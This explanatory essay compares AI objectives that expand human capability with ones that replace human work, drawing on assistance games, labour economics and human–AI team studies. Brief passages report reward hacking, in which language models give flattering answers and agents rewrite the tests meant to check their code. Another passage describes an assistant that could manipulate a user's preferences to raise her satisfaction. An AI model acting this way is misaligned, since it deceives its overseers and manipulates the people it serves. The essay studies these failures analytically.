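# Human empowerment versus substitution as an alignment objective

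## What it means to give an AI system an objective

Human empowerment, as an objective for artificial intelligence, is the proposal that designers should build AI systems whose goal is to expand what people can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *AvE*. Heavy objects block a hallway, and a person needs to get to the other end. A robot could push the objects aside so that the person can walk through, or it could pick the person up and carry them.

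The person gets there either way. Clearing the path is augmentation, because the robot raises what the person can accomplish and their own walking still matters to the result. If the robot carries the person, it performs the task in their place and the result no longer depends on their work, which makes it substitution. Du and colleagues don't claim that clearing the path is always better (it plainly isn't for somebody with a broken leg), and they concede that the boundary between assisting with a task and solving it for someone has no clear definition. Several research groups have since tried to define that boundary precisely enough for a machine to act on the definition.

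### An older disagreement

Substitution and empowerment were already separate aims when the field began. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set out to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that when he recorded his own working hours in 1957, about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He therefore proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He contrasted this with automated systems whose remaining operators mostly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He expected the partnership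 to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or 500, because he thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most things.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, aimed to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and he put no end date on this aim. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the excavation, looks up catalogue data and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings, while the architect decides what to build. Engelbart counted four means of augmentation (artefacts, language, methods of working, and training), and he wanted to improve the trained person together with the artefacts, language and methods, not just the machine. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes a present-day school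 of design with much the same view, that AI should augment people and not replace them. However, neither Licklider nor Engelbart specified a quantity for a machine to maximise.

### Agents, rewards and objectives

Defining such a quantity requires a few terms. An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, so the robot and the person in the hallway are both agents. The state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the robot, the person and each heavy object. An action is one thing an agent can do next, such as pushing a crate, lifting the person or waiting. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step.

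The objective is what training pushes upwards, and in reinforcement learning, where a system improves its policy by trial and error, it is usually the expected total of the rewards:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

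Suppose the designer gives the hallway robot a reward of 1 when the person reaches the far end, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same whether the person walks or is carried. If carrying takes 5 steps while clearing and walking take 12, then with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, carrying yields 0.59 and clearing yields 0.28, so the robot will learn to carry. No one chose substitution; the robot learns it because carrying is faster and the objective counts only arrival and speed.

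Whether that robot is "aligned" depends on what the word means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three targets called alignment. Task reliability means that a system does what its users or developers intend. A robot that carries everyone everywhere on request would fully meet this target. Social judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that highly capable future systems do not optimise for outcomes people would reject. These targets can conflict. For example, making a model hallucinate less improves its reliability but also makes it more competent, which worries those who fear a takeover. Empowerment research uses "alignment" in a sense closer to takeover avoidance, since it concerns what a capable system should optimise for. It also requires that people still have control over outcomes after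 the system has competently pursued its objective.

### When the score comes apart from the aim

A designer could patch the hallway reward, say by subtracting points for lifting people. But any reward is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and stand-ins can fail in a known way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a system can produce three outputs. The first two each turn up 49 per cent of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third turns up 2 per cent of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The designer can measure a score that is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, which the third output has in abundance. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output scores highest.

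So the worst output has the highest score, though only just. Whether this matters depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose it draws several outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The averages are then:

| Outputs drawn | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little optimisation helps, because the score correctly ranks the first output above the second, but heavy optimisation finds the rare output whose score is wrong. The score rises all the way down the table, so you can't detect the error from the score alone.

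*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect stand-in can be harmless. A score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the behaviour that optimisation seeks out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this happens in current language models, which drift towards long-winded or flattering answers and, when they work as software agents, sometimes rewrite the tests that should check their code. Goodhart's law states the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law also applies to a formula for empowerment, because making that measure an objective turns it into a target.

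### Working out what a person wants

One response is to leave the reward unwritten and have the machine find it out. Goal inference is assistance of this kind: the system first estimates what a person wants from their behaviour, then helps them get it. The standard formal version is the assistance game, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a hidden quantity, θ, which stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value it might take, and revises those probabilities as it watches what the person does. (The robot does not take over the preferences as its own. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should fetch coffee, and has no use for a cup itself.)

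Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It starts by treating every θ as equally likely and assumes that people make what they like best. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two. But the robot would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 on the second. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the objective specifies neither.

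For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated builder working alone completed 71 per cent of the target house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the builder took only 158 actions, and together they completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

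Laidlaw and colleagues say that an assistant's actions should complement the user's and not merely replace them. The shared reward doesn't quite ensure this, because it counts correct blocks no matter who places them, and the result is a success partly because the person does less. Once a robot has learned θ and is better at the task than the person, the best policy may well be for the robot to do everything. A person's wish to do some of the building could be part of θ, but then the robot has to infer that wish along with all the others.

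### Wrong models and moving goals

To infer anything from behaviour, a system needs a model of how people behave given what they want. The usual choice is the "noisily rational" (or Boltzmann-rational) person, who picks better actions more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. Suppose a person wants to reach one of two doors, and a step towards the right door is worth 1 while a step towards the wrong one is worth 0. With β = 1 they step the right way 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3, 95 per cent. The robot uses the same model to infer which door the person wants from the step they take. If it initially thought the two doors equally likely and then sees a step to the left, it gives the left door a probability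 of 73 per cent if it assumed β = 1, or 95 per cent if it assumed β = 3.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inference that assumes a person chooses perfectly tolerates no error in the model of that person, while inference that assumes they are noisily rational tolerates many kinds. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and noise describes those poorly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one far away. A robot that takes this person for noisily rational assumes that they saw both rewards, and concludes that they must value the two about equally.

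It is less clear how much damage such errors do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences, but the proof uses an adversarial construction that distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the points the robot observes. The paper also proves that under a milder assumption (roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never causes a chocolate lover to switch to vanilla), the expected error in the preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. Its experiments with real people's behaviour fitted the milder case. This is fairly hopeful for goal inference, but it doesn't help when the true goal is missing from the list of goals the robot considers, which Du and colleagues count as a separate way to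 fail.

The second difficulty is that goals change, and a better model of the person would not remove it. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant may understand both requests perfectly and still have no way to decide which one to follow. Worse, if it maximises her future satisfaction, the easiest way may be to soothe her worries about her health so that she is content with the fast food. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either gives the AI reason to influence people in undesirable ways or is so cautious that in many settings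 the AI's best course is to do nothing.

These two difficulties led some researchers to look for objectives that don't require knowing a person's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the idea to raising a child: a good parent equips the child to make decisions that matter rather than fixing the best outcome in advance. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer (2021) proposes that an agent help others by increasing the number of states they can reach, just as someone might open a door for another person without asking where they are going. Du and colleagues use "empowerment" as a technical term for how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) specify that the robot forms no beliefs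 about anyone's actual goals and instead considers a wide range of goals that people might have.

These methods still need a model of the person. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs assumptions about people's habits and a value for β, and the main theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes the person is noisily rational. Ignoring goals is also a disadvantage when they are easy to infer. In Du and colleagues' simulations, goal inference worked better whenever there were few candidate goals and the right one was among them.

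## What separates enlarging human ability from replacing it

A machine can take over a person's work and still increase what that person can accomplish, even though augmentation and substitution look like opposites in the hallway example. If a robot will carry someone wherever they ask to go, they do no walking but can reach more places than before.

The distinction between enlarging and replacing human ability combines two questions, one about capability and one about relevance. Capability is what a person can bring about, and any account of it must specify whether the person has a machine's help. Comparing what the person can do with and without the machine shows what the machine adds. Relevance is how much an outcome depends on the person's contribution, which one can test by removing the person and seeing whether the outcome changes.

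To apply the relevance test, one must specify which contribution to remove and who, if anyone, steps in. The passenger's legs contribute nothing to the trip, but the trip would not happen without the passenger's request. A single nurse can have little relevance, because when one is ill the hospital finds cover and the patients notice little. Nurses together can still have a great deal of relevance, because the wards close if they all stay away.

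Working definitions often track something close to relevance but not the same. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, count a case as augmentation when AI supports human work while people keep primary responsibility and the authority to decide. A manager who signs everything unread has both, and taking that manager away changes nothing. (Ranjit and colleagues also note that researchers dispute whether anyone can draw a clear line at all.)

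### Four combinations

A person can have either capability or relevance without the other. Brynjolfsson (2022) remarks in *The Turing Trap* that an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Those two workers fill half of the table below.

| | Others depend on their work | Nobody needs their work |
|---|---|---|
| **Can bring about a lot** | A bulldozer driver building a road | A person whose every wish machines satisfy |
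| **Can bring about little** | A labourer with a shovel, where there are no bulldozers | The same labourer once the bulldozers have come, with no other job and no money to hire one |

Labourers with shovels are relevant because the road can't be built without them, but they aren't very capable because each moves only a little earth in a day. The common fear about automation is that bulldozers will replace them and they will find no other work, losing both their relevance and the little capability they had.

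The hard case is a person who gets everything they wish for from machines, which cook, build, heal and teach promptly and well. Without the machines, this person could do no more than anyone else with bare hands, and perhaps less if old skills have faded. Their requests would stop if they were gone, but nobody else would be worse off for lack of their work.

It isn't obvious that anything is wrong here. Plenty of retired people live somewhat like this and enjoy it, and one could argue that being needed only ever mattered as a way to get other things. One reply is that the person's abilities last only as long as whoever controls the machines allows, and someone whose work nobody needs has little to bargain with. Another is that many people want their work to matter to somebody, and a machine cannot satisfy that wish by doing the work for them. A person who has this wish does not have every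 wish satisfied, so the description is false.

An AI objective that measured only capability, including that of the machines, would give this life a perfect score. One that measured only relevance would be worse, because a robot could satisfy it by wrecking the bulldozers to make the labourer indispensable again, or by leaving one crate in the hallway so that the person always had something to push.

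### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) examines human relevance across a whole economy by treating production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing, spinning, weaving, accounting and selling, and either people or capital (machines and software) can perform each task. The model orders tasks from N − 1 to N so that people's advantage over machines grows along the range. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest.

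In the simplest version of the model, every task receives a fixed slice of total income. Labour's share of income is then just the share of tasks that people do:

labour's share = N − I

total wages = output × labour's share

Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, so total wages are 60. Machines then take over another 15 per cent of the tasks, and labour's share of output falls to 45 per cent. If output stayed at 100, total wages would fall to 45. Output would have to rise by a third, to about 133, to bring them back to 60.

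Whether total wages recover depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If the total amounts of labour and machinery stay fixed, and machines do the newly automated tasks on average k times more cheaply than people did, output in the model rises by a factor of k to the power 0.15. At half the cost (k = 2), output rises by 11 per cent and total wages fall by 17 per cent. Total wages recover only when the machines do those tasks at about a seventh of the cost. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant automation than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which push people out of tasks and save little money.

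New tasks raise labour's share. In the example, N starts at 1 and I at 0.40, and automation moves I to 0.55. If people then take up new tasks that move N to 1.15, labour's share returns to 0.60. The line keeps its length, so the oldest tasks, which machines were doing, drop off the other end. Something like this happened in the United States in the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But activity moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

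Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, nearly offsetting the loss. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. Total wages per head grew about half as fast in the later period, though slower productivity growth explains more of that than the change in tasks does.

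Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share, rather than by observing which tasks move between workers and machines. They remove the part of each change that the prices of labour and capital can explain, then count the remainder as automation if it is negative and as new tasks if it is positive. This assumes competitive markets, so an industry where firms gained the power to keep more profit would look like one that had automated. They do find that the estimates agree with separate measures of automation and new work.

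In the simplest version of the model, labour's share also gives the result of the relevance test when only a few people are removed. Losing 1 per cent of the workforce reduces output by about 0.6 per cent if labour's share is 60 per cent, and by about 0.45 per cent if it is 45 per cent. Removing everyone would reduce output to zero in both cases, as long as some tasks still need a person. The workforce as a whole can therefore remain indispensable even as labour's share falls and losing any one worker reduces output by a smaller percentage.

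### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson uses this kind of economics to make an argument about power. He names it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, because he thinks the test encouraged researchers to copy people.

1. AI that lets people do things they never could before makes people and machines complements, so production still needs people. AI that copies what people already do makes machines substitutes for them.
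2. People whom production needs can bargain for income and for a voice in decisions. Much of their strength comes from knowledge in their heads, which nobody else can own. Once that knowledge is in digital form, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it.
3. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people living on that share would be in a weak position to stop anyone from taking it away.
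4. Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, and then those without power have no way to improve their situation. This is the trap.
5. Technologists, businesses and governments all have more incentive to automate than would be good for society, so the economy drifts towards it.

The first step infers too quickly that people who can do more will still be needed. Someone whose every wish is satisfied by machines can do things they never could before, but production doesn't need them. New abilities keep people indispensable only if using those abilities still takes human work.

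The same gap appears in a thought experiment Brynjolfsson uses to argue that augmentation creates more wealth. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding, pottery, weaving, cart repair and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and cheap pots, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because most of the value created since then has come from goods that didn't exist. This is a good argument against only automating existing jobs, but it doesn't show that people will do the new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention in passing that machines have the advantage in some new tasks too. If Daedalus's machines could also have invented things, the Greeks would have had new goods without anyone being employed to make them.

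The claim about redistribution is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson cites the precedent of free trade, where economists proposed compensating the losers out of the gains but, by his account, the winners grew powerful and reneged. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since production does not need their work either, but they vote and their pensions have lasted. His argument therefore depends heavily on political power following economic power, which it may do only in part.

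### The Turing Transformation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that copying a human skill need not be bad for workers. Because people have different skills, they argue, a machine that replaces one person's rare skill can open the job to everyone who lacked it.

In their model, making a product takes equal amounts of two tasks. One requires a rare skill, and anybody can do the other. Suppose there are two unskilled people for every specialist, and each person has two hours to work. The specialist spends an hour on each task, makes 1 unit of the product and can earn up to 1 for it. The unskilled people are so poor at the skilled task that no firm in the trade hires them, so they work elsewhere and earn 0.6 each.

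Now a machine does the skilled task for 0.3 per unit, so all three people can spend both hours on the common task. Each would make 2 units, but splitting the job between person and machine loses 40 per cent, leaving 1.2. The machine costs 0.36 of that, and competition for workers pushes each person's pay up to the remaining 0.84. The specialist's pay falls from as much as 1 to 0.84, the other two workers' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.84 each, and total pay rises from 2.2 to 2.52.

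The result depends on there being unskilled people to let in. If everyone were already a specialist, the same machine could only lower pay. Firms might never install it, because it leaves less per person than a specialist already produces, but the threat to install it would still weaken the specialists' bargaining position.

London taxi drivers are the best real example. They used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and then phone maps gave everyone that knowledge for free. Taxi drivers' pay fell, as Brynjolfsson would expect. But navigation apps and digital dispatch also let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues put the number driving for Uber alone at more than ten times that. They expect something similar in medicine, where diagnostic software could take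 away doctors' advantage and let nurses, who outnumber doctors about four to one, do more.

Agrawal and colleagues also point to the reverse case, in which augmentation harms some workers. Computers and the internet gave people abilities that no human had before, so they were augmentation by Brynjolfsson's definition. Yet they mostly helped educated workers who were already doing well, and computers displaced many middle-income clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the distinction between automation and augmentation is misleading and that designers should look at who gains and who loses.

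That is right about technologies but goes too far when applied to people. Phone maps both automate and augment, since they replaced the taxi driver's memory and enlarged what other drivers could do. But those other drivers gained because driving still took a person. If cars drive themselves, the new drivers will be displaced too. The model excludes this outcome only by assuming that no machine can do the common task, which here is driving. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

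Even before that, each new driver is easier to replace than a London cabbie was, because many more people can now do the job, though drivers as a group are as necessary as ever. Their capability rose, but their relevance as individuals is low. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining still applies here. When others depend on a crowd of interchangeable people, no one in the crowd has much say unless they organise.

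The distinction holds up when applied to a particular person and a particular piece of work, so the description "AI that augments" is incomplete unless it specifies whom the AI augments. In Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), the economist Michael Spence describes software that searches medical literature for a doctor as "pure augmentation." The software does augment the doctor, but it replaces an assistant whose job was to do the searching.

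### Code and theorems in 2026

In software engineering, the same change can be described as enlarging human ability or replacing it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Montoro (2026), *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

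The company did not specify what counts as a contribution, and the percentage is a poor guide to how much people still do anyway, because a tenth of 45 times as much code is four and a half times the old amount.

This is substitution if the unit is the task of writing code, since engineers no longer type nearly all of it, but it is harder to call substitution if the unit is the engineer's whole job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. The company cites Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Suppose an engineer used to spend 80 per cent of the time writing and 20 per cent reviewing. If writing became instant, the engineer would be five times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from review. Losing a reviewer would then reduce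 the amount of finished work by much more than before.

This lasts only while people are needed for review. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from essentially none in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. About 90 per cent of the work was "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The categories are Anthropic's own, but the trend towards Claude doing more of the work is fairly clear.

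Whether AI enlarges or replaces human ability depends a great deal on which person is considered. By June 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had gone eight months without writing a line of code by hand, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Cherny still had the job and presumably got more done. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people keep control of the direction and 100 of them do the work of 10,000. Those 100 could do far more than before, but the other 9,900 would keep comparable jobs only if the world wanted a hundred times as much of that work. Demand has grown enough to preserve jobs on a smaller scale. Brynjolfsson notes that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

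AI may leave people worse off even if they keep their jobs. When Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks, the tasks most exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. An engineer who loved writing code and now reviews it all day may be worse off, even if she is more capable and more relevant than before.

Usage statistics have the same problem with units. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies how people use Claude, counts just over half of conversations in its chat app as augmentation, because the user is learning, getting feedback or working on something back and forth. When other software calls the model directly, most use is automated. But somebody who spends an hour improving a contract with Claude counts as augmented, and the lawyer they would otherwise have hired doesn't appear in the data. To judge whether society as a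 whole has been augmented, we would need something like the task model to work out how much output grew and whether people found new tasks.

Mathematics allows a neater comparison because two recent results concern the same equations. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen without an outside force. Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

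For the task of finding a proof, it is about right to call OpenAI's proof substitution and the later one augmentation. The relevance test is less clear-cut. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents might not have found their proof when they did without the two of them, even though the agents carried it out. If OpenAI is right, their absence would have changed nothing in September. A record of which steps the agents performed can't settle this, because the dispute is over where the idea came from.

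Without the November proof, another group using similarly capable agents might have proved the same theorem some months later. In that case, Buckmaster and Alpöge brought the result forward by those months. That is still a real contribution, and human mathematicians have always raced one another on similar terms. Whether a human or an AI proved the theorem makes no difference to somebody who only wants to use it, and somebody who had spent years trying to prove it loses the same opportunity either way.

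## Joint performance of people and machines as a goal

The most direct way to get a machine to work with people is to score what they achieve together and use that score to train or choose the machine. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant this way.

A joint score means little until one compares it with something. Let H be what the person scores alone, M what the machine scores alone, and J what they score together. Researchers use two standards:

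J > H (the pair beats the person alone)

J > max(H, M) (the pair beats the better of the two, which is synergy)

A person working with a machine can easily outperform the same person working alone. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time can gain ten percentage points, without contributing anything, by copying every answer from a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers often call this gain "human augmentation", even when the person only copies. Synergy does require the person to contribute, because the joint score must be higher than the machine's score alone, so removing the person would lower it.

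### How much a person can add

Suppose again that the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong. Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of cases. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would pick the right one whenever either had it, so the pair would be right 98 per cent of the time.

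If the machine's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, both are wrong in 0.2 per cent of cases, so their joint accuracy can't exceed 99.8 per cent. The person can then add at most 0.8 percentage points, or eight cases in a thousand, without accounting for the time the person spends reviewing all thousand.

The person's and the machine's errors may overlap more or less than the assumption of independence implies. If the person also got wrong every case that the 90 per cent accurate machine did, the ceiling would be 90 per cent and the person would add nothing. If they never got the same case wrong, the ceiling would be 100 per cent.

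Nobody has a perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the machine's. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the 80 per cent person and the 90 per cent machine disagree on 26 per cent of them, and the machine is right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. Whoever chooses between the answers has to be right more often than that to do better than following the machine every time. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 85 per cent overall, which is worse than the machine alone. With the 99 per cent machine, the chooser has to be right in more than 96 per cent of disagreements. So as the machine improves, there is less to gain from including the person, and gaining anything takes more skill.

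### When a machine should defer

A deferral rule picks out the cases that a machine should hand to a person. The simplest one compares their chances on each case, x:

defer if h(x) − c > m(x)

Here h(x) is the person's chance of getting the case right, m(x) is the machine's, and c is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as accuracy.

The rule can produce synergy when the machine is better on average but not everywhere. Suppose the machine is right 97.5 per cent of the time on easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 60 per cent of the time on hard ones, for an average of 90 per cent. The person is right 80 per cent of the time on both. If the machine handles the easy cases and the person handles the hard ones, the pair is right 94 per cent of the time, and the person looks at only a fifth of the cases. Accuracy on the hard cases rises by 20 points, so the rule still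 defers them to the person unless the person's time is worth more than that gain.

Deferring well requires good estimates of both the machine's accuracy and the person's. An overconfident machine will keep cases it should have handed over. Estimating the person's accuracy, h(x), requires a record of how that person has done on similar cases, which few designers have. Deferring also gains nothing if the person, like the machine, gets only 60 per cent of the hard cases right.

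Suppose the machine then improves to 99 per cent, with 99.5 per cent on the easy cases and 97 per cent on the hard ones. The person is no longer better on either kind, so the rule never defers. The eight cases in a thousand where the person could have corrected the machine may still exist, but the rule cannot separate them from the rest.

### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose preregistered meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision.

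They used Hedges' g to combine results as different as accuracy and writing quality. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so a g of 0.5 is a difference of half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
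| Same, where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

So AI helped people on average, but the average pair did worse than its better member did alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was the better one. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 90 per cent.

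Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but who makes the final decision probably matters too. A bird expert can do as well as the better of the two just by ignoring the AI, whereas the reviewers could have done so only by accepting the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it, which few people do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging given how much research has gone into both.

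The figure for creative work rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not reliably different from zero, although it is significantly better than the figure for decisions. MIT Sloan (2024) was generous when it wrote, in its October announcement of the results, that teams "showed much potential" in creative tasks.

These results are partly out of date because the experiments end seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where one would expect a partnership to matter most. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval so wide that the true effect could easily be zero.

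More recent evidence for synergy comes from combining diagnoses by people and AI models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because people and AI make systematically different errors, which partly cancel out. Groups with several people and several models did best.

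The earlier example suggests why adding people helps. When one person disagrees with the 90 per cent machine, the machine is more likely to be right, because its odds are 9 to 1 and the person's are 4 to 1. But when two such people agree and their errors are independent, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, enough to outvote the machine. A majority vote of the three is right 93 per cent of the time. Outvoting a 99 per cent machine, whose odds are 99 to 1, would take four such people in complete agreement. As machines improve, groups can therefore maintain synergy for longer than pairs can, but they need more and more people to do it.

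### When the machine is far ahead

Microsoft's diagnosis study, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), found a much wider gap between person and machine. Its benchmark turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how the doctor or AI starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, and commits to a diagnosis when ready. A language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests.

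On these very hard cases, Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

When the system is this much more accurate than the physician, the weaker standard is trivial to meet. A physician who simply copied the system's answers would go from 36 to 83 per cent, which would count as a great success for human augmentation. Synergy becomes very hard to reach. If errors were independent, a perfect rule for choosing between physician and system would be right 89 per cent of the time, so the physician could add at most about 6 points. In cases where exactly one of them was right, it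 would be the system about nine times in ten, and the physician would have to recognise the remaining tenth to improve on the system's answers.

It is unknown whether any physician can do that. EconoTimes gives scores for the system and for individual physicians, but none for a physician working with the system. Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital will also compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. Without a combined score, J is unknown and synergy cannot be tested.

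The comparison may also understate what physicians contribute. It used simulated cases without teams of specialists and did not measure patient outcomes. Physicians could use only the bedside observations already recorded in the file.

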